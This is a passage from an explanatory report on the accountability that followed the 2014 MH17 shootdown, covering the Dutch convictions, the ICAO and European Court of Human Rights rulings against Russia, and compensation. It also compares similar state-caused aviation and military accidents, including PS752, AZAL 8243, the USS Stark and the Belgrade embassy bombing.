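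In the second half of June, Aksyonov and the deputy head of Russian military intelligence asked for heavier air defences at a meeting in Putin's executive office in Moscow. By then separatists had shot down a large Ukrainian transport plane, and Ukrainian aircraft had begun to fly higher in response, so the separatists needed missiles with a longer range. The investigators had information that officials then put the request to Putin and that Russia granted it. They called this strong but not conclusive evidence that Putin made the decision. They do not know whether the request mentioned a Buk, or whether anyone had decided to lend this launcher before the convoy left Kursk. The Russian government denies that any Russian Buk was in eastern Ukraine.

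### Did interested states run the inquiry?

Russia has complained that Ukraine was on the investigation team and Russia was not. The complaint has some merit, because Ukraine was fighting the separatists and was the obvious alternative suspect. Its security service, the SBU, also supplied much of the evidence. The Netherlands, which lost the most citizens, provided the lead investigators, the prosecutors and the judges.

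Ukraine was included in the investigation team because the aircraft had crashed on its territory. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *The criminal investigation by the Joint Investigation Team (JIT)* explains that other members of the team checked the evidence, and that Dutch and Australian investigators were permanently based in Ukraine until February 2022. The Hague District Court accepted that prosecutors had acknowledged when material came from the SBU, Ukraine's security service, and had taken steps to verify it. However, the judges rebuked the prosecutors for publishing evidence online during the trial, in "blatant disregard" of a court decision.

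The evidence came from many sources, which makes it harder to argue that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, faked it. Even if the SBU could have faked a telephone call, the call would have had to agree with phone-mast records, a photograph taken from a balcony and videos shot by people along the road. The court thought it inconceivable that anyone could have fabricated so much consistent evidence so quickly without leaving a trace.

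Russia also damaged its own credibility. At its press conference on 21 July 2014, the defence ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter had been near MH17 and that a Ukrainian Buk had been within range. Russian officials mostly favoured the fighter explanation until the second half of 2015, when the Safety Board shared its provisional finding that a Buk was responsible. They then focused on the Ukrainian Buk. New evidence can justify a change of explanation, but the court also found that material from the Russian authorities had repeatedly turned out to be forged or to show clear signs of tampering.

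An international tribunal might have answered some of Russia's complaint, because its judges would not have come from a court in the Netherlands, the country that had lost the most people. It would still have relied on much of the same evidence. Malaysia and the other countries on the investigation team proposed a tribunal to the Security Council, and on 29 July 2015 eleven of the fifteen members voted for it. China, Angola and Venezuela abstained, and Russia vetoed it, arguing that a tribunal was premature and questioning whether the investigation was impartial. After the veto, the countries on the team agreed to hold the trial in the Netherlands.

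### Who fired the missile?

Investigators have never publicly established who was in the launcher. A Buk launcher of this type normally has a crew of four, and only the commander may fire. Investigators linked one phone number to the crew, but the phone was active in Ukraine only on 17 July, and nobody had been tapping it. Taps on the separatists' phones do not identify the crew either. Leonid Kharchenko, who organised the launcher's escort, was last heard on an intercepted call at 14:10, more than two hours before the shootdown, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2021).

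The Joint Investigation Team found documents naming 193 members of the brigade who had gone to the border region from 15 July. Among the soldiers who may have been there, it identified 35 officers with the rank and position to operate a launcher, and seven others who had worked as operators or drivers. The team heard second-hand that three officers may have been crew members or supervisors, but it could not confirm this and has kept their names secret. In 2022, Twitter users circulated the names and photographs of four other soldiers, but the team found nothing to connect them to the shootdown.

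There is good evidence that the separatists thought they had hit a military aircraft. The Russian television channel LifeNews began reporting at 16:34, fourteen minutes after the missile struck, that rebels had shot down an An-26, a Ukrainian military transport plane. A social media page using Girkin's nickname made the same claim three minutes later, though he denied writing it. The photographer Jérôme Sessini recalled that a separatist press officer had called him to say a military plane had been shot down. M58 said the fighters were joyful at first, then horrified when they learned that the aircraft was an airliner. Later that day, the posts changed or disappeared, and LifeNews began to blame Ukrainian forces.

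These reactions make misidentification by far the most likely explanation, and the court also inferred that the launch was a mistake. But the reactions show what people on the ground believed, not what the crew saw on their screens. A full Buk battalion has a command vehicle and a separate radar vehicle as well as launchers, while the pictures of the route show a single launcher. Its crew may have had a poorer view of air traffic than a full battalion would have, but nobody can confirm this without their account.

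Unlike the investigators of Iran Air 655, who had the cruiser's data tapes and could question its crew, the MH17 investigators do not know what orders the missile crew had, what they had been told to expect, or whether someone else told them to fire. When the team suspended its inquiry in 2023, the Dutch police chief Andy Kraag said that any further evidence would have to come from Russia (Dutch Public Prosecution Service, *JIT MH17*, 2023). The team kept its witness line open in case someone there decides to talk.

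## What punishment and compensation followed the MH17 findings?

Western governments acted against Russia before investigators had reached their conclusions. The European Union agreed on its first sanctions against whole sectors of the Russian economy on 29 July 2014, twelve days after the shootdown and nine days before the Joint Investigation Team formed. A Dutch criminal court convicted three men in 2022, and in 2025 the ICAO Council and the European Court of Human Rights held Russia itself responsible. Russia rejects these findings, and there is no sign that it has paid the families anything.

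### Were the 2014 sanctions a punishment for MH17?

Before the shootdown, the EU had responded to Russia's seizure of Crimea and its support for the separatists mostly by freezing the assets of individuals and a few companies. Several member states were reluctant to risk their trade with Russia. Afterwards, the EU barred the largest Russian state banks from raising long-term money in Europe, banned new arms deals and restricted exports of equipment for difficult oil projects. It left out natural gas, on which many member states depended.

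| Date in 2014 | Step |
|---|---|
| 16 July | The United States restricts lending to two Russian banks and two energy companies; EU leaders agree to widen their own measures |
| 17 July | A missile destroys MH17 |
| 22 July | EU foreign ministers ask for proposals on finance, arms and energy technology |
| 29 July | EU governments agree on the package; the United States adds three more banks |
| 31 July | The EU adopts the package |
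| 7 August | Russia bans many food imports from countries that have imposed sanctions |

The shootdown probably made the EU impose sanctions sooner and go further with them than it otherwise would have. But the American measures came a day before the shootdown, so sanctions were already getting tougher because of the war. When the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission announced the EU's package, they first cited the annexation of territory and the destabilisation of a neighbouring country, and then the killing of almost 300 civilians.

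The 2014 sanctions were mainly a punishment for the war in eastern Ukraine, and MH17 helped governments agree on them. In March 2015 EU leaders tied the economic sanctions to the Minsk agreements, which were meant to end the fighting. Russia could have admitted its part in the shootdown and paid every family without meeting that condition for lifting them. After KAL 007, by contrast, the White House had tied its aviation sanctions partly to an apology and compensation.

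Governments later imposed much smaller penalties specifically for MH17. In July 2023, for example, Australia imposed financial sanctions and travel bans on two of the men convicted in The Hague and on a colonel from the Russian brigade that supplied the launcher.

### Why a Dutch court called it murder

The verdict came on 17 November 2022. The District Court of The Hague's *Life imprisonment for causing Flight MH17 to crash* summarises the judges' reasons for convicting three men in their absence and acquitting a fourth:

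- Sergey Dubinskiy, a senior commander in the separatist DPR, had taken the initiative to bring the Buk launcher to Ukraine and directed its transport. The court sentenced him to life imprisonment.
- Leonid Kharchenko had arranged the launcher's escort and had it guarded at the launch site. He also received a life sentence.
- Igor Girkin, the DPR's military commander, received a life sentence because he had the power to decide how his forces used such a weapon, accepted that people would die, and worked to get the launcher out of sight afterwards.
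- Oleg Pulatov knew about the launcher and had met Kharchenko on its way to the field. The judges acquitted him because they found no evidence that he had contributed in any important way to its use.

None of these men was in the launcher. The judges accepted that its crew had probably mistaken MH17 for a military aircraft, but still found intent and premeditation. Firing a Buk takes planning, transport and a trained crew, and anyone who uses one knows that nobody aboard the target will survive. The crew therefore meant to kill the people in the aircraft, even if it was wrong about who they were. Criminal law often treats mistaken identity this way, so that a man who shoots a stranger he takes for his enemy has still committed murder.

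That reasoning would also cover a soldier who shoots down an enemy bomber, but members of a state's armed forces normally have combatant immunity, which protects them from prosecution for lawful acts of war. The judges found abundant signs that the DPR had been taking direction from Russia since mid-May 2014. This made the war international, so such immunity could apply. But Russia and the accused denied any Russian involvement, so the court refused to treat DPR fighters as part of the Russian armed forces.

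Russia's denial thus deprived the accused of their best defence, combatant immunity. Even if Russia had admitted its connection to them, the defence might have failed, because immunity covers only lawful acts of war and a court could have found the attack too careless to qualify. The officers of the Vincennes also fired deliberately at an aircraft full of people, but they belonged to a navy that acknowledged them. A state that fights through people it disowns can avoid some of the blame, but it exposes them to murder charges.

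Girkin's conviction is the easiest to question. The judges thought it highly plausible that he had known about this launcher beforehand, but found no proof of it. They inferred that he accepted its use, based partly on the fact that his forces were already shooting down aircraft. No higher court examined that inference because nobody appealed.

The three men have served none of their sentences. Russia's constitution forbids it to extradite its citizens, and two of the three are Russian. Girkin did go to prison in Russia, but for inciting extremism. A Moscow court sentenced him to four years in January 2024, after he had criticized the government's handling of its invasion of Ukraine.

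Vladimir Putin has immunity as head of state, so a Dutch court can't try him over the decision to supply the launcher until he leaves office, according to Радіо Свобода's *Суд визнав відповідальність Росії*.

### An order to negotiate

The Dutch criminal court did not rule on whether Russia owed anything as a state. Australia and the Netherlands had taken that question to the ICAO Council in March 2022, as the American Society of International Law recorded. The two countries argued that Russia had broken Article 3 bis, the Chicago Convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft.

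On 12 May 2025 the Council found in their favour. The Dutch foreign minister, Caspar Veldkamp, called the decision a message that "states cannot violate international law with impunity" (Government of the Netherlands, *ICAO Council*, 2025). The two governments then asked the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparation.

The Council did so when it adopted its written decision on 30 June. Diplomats told a meeting in Vienna that the Council had ordered all three governments to begin good-faith talks immediately on full reparation and its forms (PR OSCE Vienna, *1528th Meeting of the Permanent Council*, 2025). The headline of Australian Aviation's *Russia ordered to pay reparations for MH17 attack* overstates this order. In the article itself, the Australian foreign minister, Penny Wong, said that the Council had ordered Russia to negotiate. The talks would still have to settle how much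 Russia should pay, and to whom.

The Chicago Convention also gives ICAO little power to enforce such an order. ICAO's Assembly can suspend the voting rights of a state that defaults on its duties in a dispute, but it cannot seize money.

Russia refused to recognise the decision. In September 2026 the five governments behind the criminal investigation issued the *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which repeated their demand for accountability. It mentioned Russia's appeal but not any talks with Moscow.

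### Russia appeals to the International Court of Justice

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025 (Case 201). Wong called the appeal "deplorable", according to Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*.

Russia says it has nine grounds of appeal, concerning jurisdiction, the applicable law, the facts and the procedure, according to an Associated Press report in Editorji's *Russia Appeals ICAO Ruling on MH17 Downing at UN Court* (2025).

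Russia's argument with the widest consequences, quoted from its application by The Moscow Times (2025), is that the Chicago Convention "does not apply to situations of armed conflict". Article 89 of the Convention gives this some support, because it preserves the freedom of action of states affected by a war. The argument is awkward for Russia, which denies that it was fighting in Ukraine in 2014, although lawyers may argue both that a treaty does not apply and that their client did nothing. If the judges accepted the argument in full, Article 3 bis would be weakest during armed conflicts, when civil aircraft most need its protection and when missiles destroyed both Iran Air 655 and MH17. The laws of war would still protect civilians in such conflicts, but the families' governments could no longer use ICAO to enforce them.

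Russia also attacks the way the Council handled the evidence. According to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges, and that they had "rubber-stamped" an investigation by hostile countries. She is right that members represent governments, and politics probably had some influence on the Council's milder treatment of the United States over Iran Air 655. But this does not make the Council wrong about MH17, and Russia gave up a chance to answer the case when it stayed away from the final phase.

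The International Court of Justice has never before reviewed an ICAO Council ruling on the merits of a dispute (who was right). Its earlier decisions in such appeals concerned preliminary objections, mainly over whether the Council could hear a case.

Foysal's *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* argues that the judges should examine both the law and the facts for themselves, while giving some weight to the Council's view that the Dutch Safety Board and the Joint Investigation Team were reliable. The argument rests partly on a 2020 appeal involving Qatar, in which the court said it need not consider annulling a legally correct decision over procedural faults. If the judges take the same approach to MH17, Russia's complaints about procedure will help it little unless it can also show that the Council was wrong.

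Foysal is less convincing on how much the judges should defer to the Council about the evidence. Russia objects that the Netherlands led the investigation and then brought the case, and that a council of diplomats accepted its results. Relying on the Council's judgement would leave that objection unanswered. The judges can answer it by examining the evidence themselves, and the metal fragments, photographs and phone records would probably persuade them.

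Russia filed its full written argument on 29 June 2026, according to TASS. The director of the foreign ministry's legal department told the state news agency РИА Новости, in *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026), that the Netherlands and Australia would respond next and a long oral stage would follow.

Zakharova said in November 2026 that the case had reached the merits and that the Council's decision was "frozen", according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). ПРАЙМ is a Russian state agency and not a neutral source, but the decision does appear to be frozen, because Article 86 of the Chicago Convention suspends Council decisions of this kind until the court decides the appeal. Russia therefore has no duty under the ICAO decision to negotiate for now. If it loses the appeal, that duty will return, and the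 parties will still have to agree on a sum.

### A human-rights court faults the failure to check

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on 9 July 2025, nine days after the Council adopted its written decision. Ukraine and the Netherlands had brought the case, which also covered years of Russian abuses in Ukraine. Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022, but the court can still judge Russia's actions before then. Russia argued its side at the admissibility stage and later stopped taking part.

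The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life, even though it thought the crew had most likely fired in the "mistaken belief" that MH17 was a military aircraft. The court's *Q&A* (2025) explains that nobody had taken any measures to verify the target or protect the people aboard, which the court saw as "a cavalier attitude to civilians at risk". Dutch judges had held that the mistake did not remove the crew's intent to kill, but the European court did not need to find intent, because a state can breach the right to life through carelessness.

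The court also criticised Russia for lending out the launcher without taking any measures to reduce the risk it posed to airliners. The judges recalled this in a later case, the European Court of Human Rights' *Ioppa and Others v. Ukraine* (2026), and noted that the launcher's crew had no radar that could tell friend from foe. Someone in Russia could have dealt with this before the launcher crossed the border, for instance by sending the equipment or information needed to recognise civilian flights. They would have had more time to decide than the crew, who may have had only seconds.

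The court could hold Russia responsible without knowing who operated the launcher because it had found, in an earlier decision dated 30 November 2022, that Russia had "effective control" over the launch site when the missile was fired. In this court's case law, the phrase can mean control of an area, which is a broader test than the one in the Nicaragua case. The broader test suits cases like this one, where the supplier is known but the crew hasn't been identified.

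The court found that Russia also breached the Convention after the crash by failing to investigate effectively, refusing to cooperate with the Dutch-led inquiry, and disclosing inaccurate and fabricated information. It also found that the relatives' suffering, caused by both the shootdown and its aftermath, amounted to inhuman treatment. Because the judges treated the cover-up as a wrong in itself, it has added to the compensation Russia may owe. No court ruled on what the Soviet cover-up after KAL 007 did to the families.

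### Will the court award damages?

Accounts differ on whether the Strasbourg court will award money for MH17 itself. It has the power to do so, but its judgment postponed the question. The judges separated the Dutch case from Ukraine's so that they could consider each government's claim on its own. The court's registry described that as the next step and said the judges would take account of international developments, including the ICAO case. In the Ioppa case in January 2026, the court summarised its MH17 rulings and mentioned no award.

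More than 500 relatives have also brought their own claims to the European Court of Human Rights, in four applications. The court can now examine these because it has settled the main issues between the governments.

Collecting any award will be harder. Russia told the court that from 16 March 2022 it would not enforce the court's judgments or pay damages. The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia would not honour the MH17 ruling and considered it insignificant, according to Observador's *Tribunal Europeu condena Rússia pelo abate do voo MH17* (2025). European governments are setting up a scheme to compensate Ukraine for war damage, but its register covers only damage since 24 February 2022, which excludes the 2014 shootdown.

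### Could Ukraine also owe the families?

Some relatives sued Ukraine for leaving its upper airspace open over a war zone. Ukraine had closed the airspace below 26,000 feet to airliners in June 2014, when it believed the separatists had only shoulder-launched missiles. On 14 July someone shot down a Ukrainian transport aircraft at about 21,300 feet, beyond the reach of such missiles, and Ukraine raised the limit to 32,000 feet. MH17 was flying above the new limit, at 33,000 feet, when it was shot down three days later.

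The relatives had a reasonable argument. By the evening of 16 July, two Ukrainian military aircraft had been hit at heights that shoulder-launched missiles could not reach, and the Dutch Safety Board later concluded that the weapons used must have been able to reach airliners. But Ukraine suspected Russian fighter jets in both incidents, and the Buk launcher reached separatist territory only the night before the shootdown. Dutch military intelligence concluded that a short-range weapon had brought down one of the two aircraft, a transport plane.

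On 20 January 2026, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the claims in the Ioppa case because the relatives had not first taken their complaints to the Ukrainian authorities. The court did not decide who was right, so its decision is not a finding that Ukraine had been careful enough.

Russia complains that the ICAO Council ignored Ukraine's decision to leave the airspace open. Even if Ukraine was careless, that would not obviously reduce what Russia owes the Netherlands and Australia, which had no control over the airspace. Lowenfeld had made a similar point about Iran Air 655.

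### Who has paid the families?

| Source of money | What the families have received |
|---|---|
| Russia | Apparently nothing |
| The three convicted men | Apparently nothing, though a court awarded more than €16 million against them |
| The Dutch state | €16.5 million in August 2023, as an advance on that award |
| Malaysia Airlines | Confidential settlements with many families |

The District Court of The Hague assessed 306 claims from relatives under Ukrainian law and awarded more than €16 million for emotional and other non-financial harm. If every claim had succeeded, the average award would have been a little over €50,000 per claim. Ukrainian law gave same-sex partners no right to compensation, but the judges refused to apply that exclusion because it was discriminatory.

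The Dutch state advanced the compensation because it was extremely uncertain whether the convicted men would ever pay, according to NH Nieuws' *MH17 kostte Nederland tot nu toe ruim 166 miljoen euro*. The families waited nine years for the money, longer than the Iranian families of the Iran Air 655 victims, and it came from the country that had lost the most citizens.

Malaysia Airlines separately owed compensation under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which requires an airline to pay proven damages up to a fixed limit for each passenger killed in an accident, even if it did nothing wrong. This made it easier for the MH17 families to get compensation from the airline than it had been for the KAL 007 families, who had to prove wilful misconduct to recover more than a capped amount. In July 2016, shortly before the two-year deadline for suing, lawyers for many of the Dutch families said the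 families had settled.

The family of Quinn Schansman, an 18-year-old American and Dutch citizen who died on the flight, sued Russian banks in New York in 2019. They accuse the state-owned Sberbank and others of handling money for the separatists. In October 2025, RIA Novosti reported that Sberbank would continue to defend itself in the American courts. A private lawsuit could reach assets that an order against the Russian government cannot, but the family would have to prove that the bank was legally liable for helping the separatists.

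### What it has cost the Netherlands

The Dutch government asked its national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, to keep a running total of the state's MH17 costs so that the government can claim the money back. The total was €198.6 million by the end of 2023 (Algemene Rekenkamer (2024)) and €209.8 million by the end of 2024 (Algemene Rekenkamer (2025)). By the end of 2025 it was €220.5 million, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kosten MH17-ramp voor overheid vorig jaar verder opgelopen*.

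| Costs from summer 2014 to the end of | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About €166 million | |
| 2023 | €198.6 million | €32.4 million |
| 2024 | €209.8 million | €11.2 million |
| 2025 | €220.5 million | Nearly €11 million |

The advance to the relatives accounts for about half of the increase in 2023, so the total already includes it. Much of the increase in 2025 came from price adjustments to earlier costs. The state was also still paying to keep a high-security court complex near Amsterdam's airport available in case of further proceedings.

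By the end of 2022, the Dutch state had spent more than €53 million on investigating the crash, over three times what the court awarded the families. It also paid for bringing home the dead, supporting relatives, and diplomacy. The auditors gathered cost figures from 83 public bodies, including 59 municipalities. One bill was €365 for cleaning the soft toys of children who had died.

The Netherlands formally held Russia liable in 2018 and wants compensation for both the state and the relatives. The Dutch total of €220.5 million leaves out the relatives' own losses, so any claim for those would be additional. Even if Russia eventually agrees to talk, the Netherlands may have to settle for less than its full costs, as Canada did over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954.

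## What happened after other lethal mistakes between states?

KAL 007, Iran Air 655 and MH17 may be misleading examples, because a great power was responsible each time and the injured states had little leverage over it. This section compares them with eight less famous accidents. Four involved airliners, three involved other attacks or stray missiles, and one involved a satellite that killed nobody.

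### Israel and a lost Libyan airliner

On 21 February 1973 Libyan Arab Airlines flight 114, a Boeing 727 bound for Cairo, lost its way in a sandstorm and crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai, which Israel occupied at the time. Two Israeli fighters signalled it to land, but the crew turned back towards the canal. The fighters fired, and 108 of the 113 people aboard died when the airliner crash-landed.

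The Israeli pilots could see that it was an airliner, but their commanders mistakenly feared that it was on a terrorist mission. The chief of staff, David Elazar, approved the order to fire. Israel had not set out to kill ordinary passengers, but it meant to force the aircraft down and accepted the danger to anyone inside, so the case fits the definition of accidental harm only loosely.

Israeli fighters shot down Libyan Arab Airlines Flight 114 over the Sinai on 21 February 1973. Israel acknowledged this the same day and blamed the crew for ignoring the fighters' signals. Within days the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, conceded an "error of judgment". Israel paid the families compensation without admitting legal liability, and the ICAO Council condemned the attack that June. No Israeli officer is known to have been punished.

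Libya may have come close to using force. In 1974, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt said that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had ordered an Egyptian submarine based in Libya to sink the Queen Elizabeth 2, a British liner taking passengers to Israel for the country's 25th anniversary. Sadat said he had countermanded the order. He had fallen out with Gaddafi by then, so his account is not proof that this happened.

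### Ukraine and the missile that kept flying

On 4 October 2001, Siberia Airlines flight 1812 exploded over the Black Sea on its way from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, killing all 78 people aboard. Ukrainian forces holding an exercise in Crimea that day had fired a long-range S-200 missile at a target drone. Another missile destroyed the drone first, and the S-200, which homes on radar reflections, apparently flew on until it picked up the airliner roughly 250 kilometres from the launch site. Nobody had aimed at the airliner or misidentified it.

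The Ukrainian defence ministry denied that its missile could have reached the aircraft, and President Vladimir Putin at first accepted the denial. American officials disputed it, and investigators found metal pellets from a warhead in the wreckage. About nine days after the crash, Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksandr Kuzmuk, apologised to the victims' relatives. He lost his post later that month but returned to it in 2004.

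In late 2003 Ukraine agreed with Israel and Russia to pay ex gratia compensation of about $200,000 for each victim. But when the airline sued in Kyiv for the lost aircraft, the Ukrainian government disputed that its missile was responsible, despite having apologized, and the courts rejected the airline's claim. A state can therefore partly withdraw an admission when money depends on it.

### Iran and flight 752

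Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv on 8 January 2020, about four hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that American forces used. The Revolutionary Guards expected the United States to strike back and had placed mobile air-defence launchers around Tehran, one of them near a routine flight path, but Iran left its airspace open. Two minutes after take-off, the crew of that launcher fired at the Boeing 737, then fired again 30 seconds later. All 176 people aboard died, most of them Iranian nationals.

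Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain set out this sequence in *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2023), their joint application to the International Court of Justice. The four states are suing Iran, but much of their account rests on Iran's own accident report and on a televised statement by Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force. Hajizadeh said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and fired without permission. Iran's aviation authority also blamed a misaligned radar, according to TRT World's *Iran to pay $150,000 to each family of Ukraine crash victims*.

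Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. Hajizadeh later said he had told the authorities on the first morning that the Guards had probably hit one of Iran's own planes. The general staff then isolated everyone who knew. On 9 January, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced that intelligence pointed to a missile. Iran's civil aviation chief insisted the next day that no missile had hit the plane. He may not have been told, but the military's leaders had been. Iran admitted the shootdown on 11 January, after bulldozers had cleared the main crash site.

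A military court tried ten people behind closed doors, none of them senior officials. In April 2023 Iranian media reported that it had convicted all ten and sentenced the launcher's commander to 13 years in prison. If the report is accurate, he is the only person in any of the airliner cases to receive a prison term from his own government for the shootdown. Many relatives had already withdrawn their complaints because they did not accept the court as legitimate.

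At the end of 2020, Iran's cabinet approved $150,000 for each victim's family. Ukraine rejected the amount, which Iran had set without negotiating. It equaled what Iran had accepted in 1996 for each Iran Air 655 victim who earned no wages, but after inflation it was worth only about three-fifths as much. Iran later told the four governments that it had dealt with compensation, though it is unclear how many families have received anything. An Ontario court awarded relatives of six victims 107 million Canadian dollars, which Iran has not paid.

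The four governments are pursuing Iran under two treaties:

| | Montreal Convention | Chicago Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | International Court of Justice | ICAO Council, with an appeal to the court |
| Claim | Iran failed to prevent the shootdown and to investigate and prosecute it properly | Iran broke Article 3 bis |
| Begun | July 2023 | January 2024 |
| Iran's response | Objections to the court's jurisdiction and the claim's admissibility, January 2025 | Objections that the Council rejected in March 2025; an appeal that April |
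| Four states' latest filing | Reply to the objections, May 2025 | Written answer to the appeal, March 2026 |
| Position in August 2026 | No ruling on the objections | Council case on hold until the court decides the appeal |

The International Court of Justice (2025) recorded Iran's objections in the Montreal case. *The Case Timeline*, by the victims' families' association PS752 Justice, lists the later steps. Interfax-Ukraine also reported the March filing in *Ukraine, Canada, Sweden, UK jointly file counter-memorial against Iran* (2026). More than six years after the shootdown, no international judge has ruled on whether Iran broke either treaty.

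In the International Court of Justice's *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84* (2025), Iran calls the shootdown an unintentional human error and says in good faith that it breached neither treaty. The Chicago Convention requires states to try negotiation first, and Iran argues that the four governments never sincerely tried, because they insisted that Iran admit a breach before any talks. Brazil's representative on the Council agreed that such a demand is hard to reconcile with genuine negotiation.

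That is a fair criticism of the demand, but it probably won't win the appeal. The four governments had exchanged notes with Iran for more than two years, and they say Iran kept replying that there was nothing left to discuss. Iran's complaints about procedure look stronger on the facts. The Council gave each side half an hour, asked no questions, and rejected two separate objections in a single secret vote, by 21 to 4 with 8 abstentions. It then reworded part of its reasons. But in the Qatar appeal of 2020, the court showed little interest in procedural faults.

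Iran had itself faced this argument in its case over Iran Air 655, when American lawyers objected that it had not tried hard enough to negotiate before suing.

### Russia and flight 8243

Russia has never admitted any part in MH17, but it eventually settled with Azerbaijan over a more recent shootdown. On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, when Russian air-defence missiles exploded close to it. Russian controllers sent the damaged plane across the Caspian Sea, and it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Of the 67 people aboard, 38 died. Those aboard included 42 Azerbaijanis and 16 Russians, according to ČT24's *Rusko vyplatí odškodné za sestřelení ázerbájdžánského letounu*.

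Russia's aviation authority first suggested that birds had hit the aircraft. Three days later Putin apologised to Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, because the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but did not say Russian forces had caused it. Aliyev then demanded an admission, punishment of those responsible and compensation. He could press hard because the aircraft had come down outside Russia, with 29 survivors and a fuselage full of shrapnel holes.

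The admission came after nine and a half months, on 9 October 2025, when Putin met Aliyev in Dushanbe. Putin said that Russian forces had fired two missiles at Ukrainian drones, and that the missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner because of a technical fault. JAMnews' *Deal on Azerbaijani plane downed by Russian air defences* reported that he promised compensation and punishment. If Putin's account is accurate, the crew had the right target and the weapon failed, so the error was not a misidentification. The account is also convenient, because it clears the crew of carelessness. Kazakhstan's investigators had not finished their work by April 2026.

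On 15 April 2026, the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced a settlement over the Azerbaijan Airlines crash. Their statement, printed in Report's *Russia to pay compensation over AZAL plane crash* (2026), attributes the crash to the "unintended operation" of an air-defence system in Russian airspace, but the ministries did not name the system's owner. OC Media's *Russia agrees to pay compensation for Azerbaijan Airlines crash* notes that they also did not disclose the sum, who would receive it or when.

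It is unclear whether Russian state money has reached the families. In 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said that a Russian insurer had paid the airline 1.003 billion roubles for the aircraft and had paid victims and relatives 358.4 million roubles (about $4.5 million). Azerbaijan objected, correctly, that an insurance payout is not the Russian state paying a debt. JAMnews suggested that the April deal partly formalised these insurance payments. This is possible, but outsiders can't check it while the terms are secret.

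Nobody appears to have been punished. Russian investigators closed their criminal case, and Azerbaijan's foreign minister, Jeyhun Bayramov, said in December 2025 that this raised "very serious questions". The April statement did not mention punishment, and Azerbaijan seems to have dropped that demand to get the other two.

Azerbaijan had never threatened force. It suspended direct flights, and Aliyev stayed away from Putin's summit in December 2025, though his office gave a busy schedule as the reason. The quarrel had other causes, including the deaths of two Azerbaijanis during Russian police raids in June 2025. Mironov (2026) reported in *РФ и Азербайджан урегулировали все вопросы, связанные с авиакатастрофой AZAL* that on 17 July 2026 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, declared every issue over the crash settled. The same day, Bayramov said direct flights would soon resume, according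 to The Moscow Times' *Azerbaijan and Russia to Restore Direct Flights Halted After Deadly Plane Crash* (2026).

### Iraq and the frigate Stark

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hunting for ships trading with Iran fired two missiles into the American frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, sent his regrets the next day, but Iraq maintained that the ship had been inside its declared war zone, which the United States disputed. Iraq did not let American investigators question the pilot, so his reasons for firing remain unknown.

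In 1989 Iraq agreed to pay $27.4 million for the deaths aboard the USS Stark, while denying that it was legally required to. Reports conflict on whether Iraq punished the pilot. The US Navy removed the Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, from command and reprimanded him and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons. Both men left the service.

The United States did not retaliate against Iraq, and President Reagan called Iran the real villain because it would not end the war. A year later, the officers of the Vincennes were not reprimanded, although they had fired too readily. American captains could see from the two cases that holding fire too long was more likely to end their careers than firing too soon.

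### The United States and the Chinese embassy

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The bombs landed where the crew had aimed them, but the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement office a few hundred metres away. It had used a crude method to estimate the office's position from street numbers, and the databases that should have caught the error still listed the embassy at its old address.

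NATO admitted the mistake within a day, and President Bill Clinton apologised. China did not accept the explanation. Its doubts were understandable, because this was the only target in the campaign that the CIA had proposed on its own, and the United States had boasted of how precise its strikes were. But no public evidence shows that anyone hit the embassy on purpose. The American account also includes details that someone inventing a story would have little reason to include, such as an intelligence officer who doubted the target and tried to say so before the strike.

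Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing for days and burned the consul's residence in Chengdu. China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights and arms control, but did not use force.

The United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, a payment it called voluntary, and $28 million for the embassy building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American diplomatic property. The CIA admitted its error at once but took almost a year to discipline anyone. In April 2000 it dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees.

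### A stray missile in Poland

On 15 November 2022, during a heavy Russian attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. An attack on Poland could have drawn all of NATO into the war. The Associated Press, citing an unnamed American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but it withdrew the story the next day. President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine also blamed Russia and called the strike an attack on collective security.

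The Polish government correctly said that the missile was Russian-made, but this did not show who had fired it, because Ukraine used the same types. President Joe Biden said within hours that a launch from Russia was unlikely. The next day Poland and NATO said that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably gone astray, and that Russia was ultimately to blame because it was attacking Ukraine. Polish experts later confirmed that the missile was Ukrainian.

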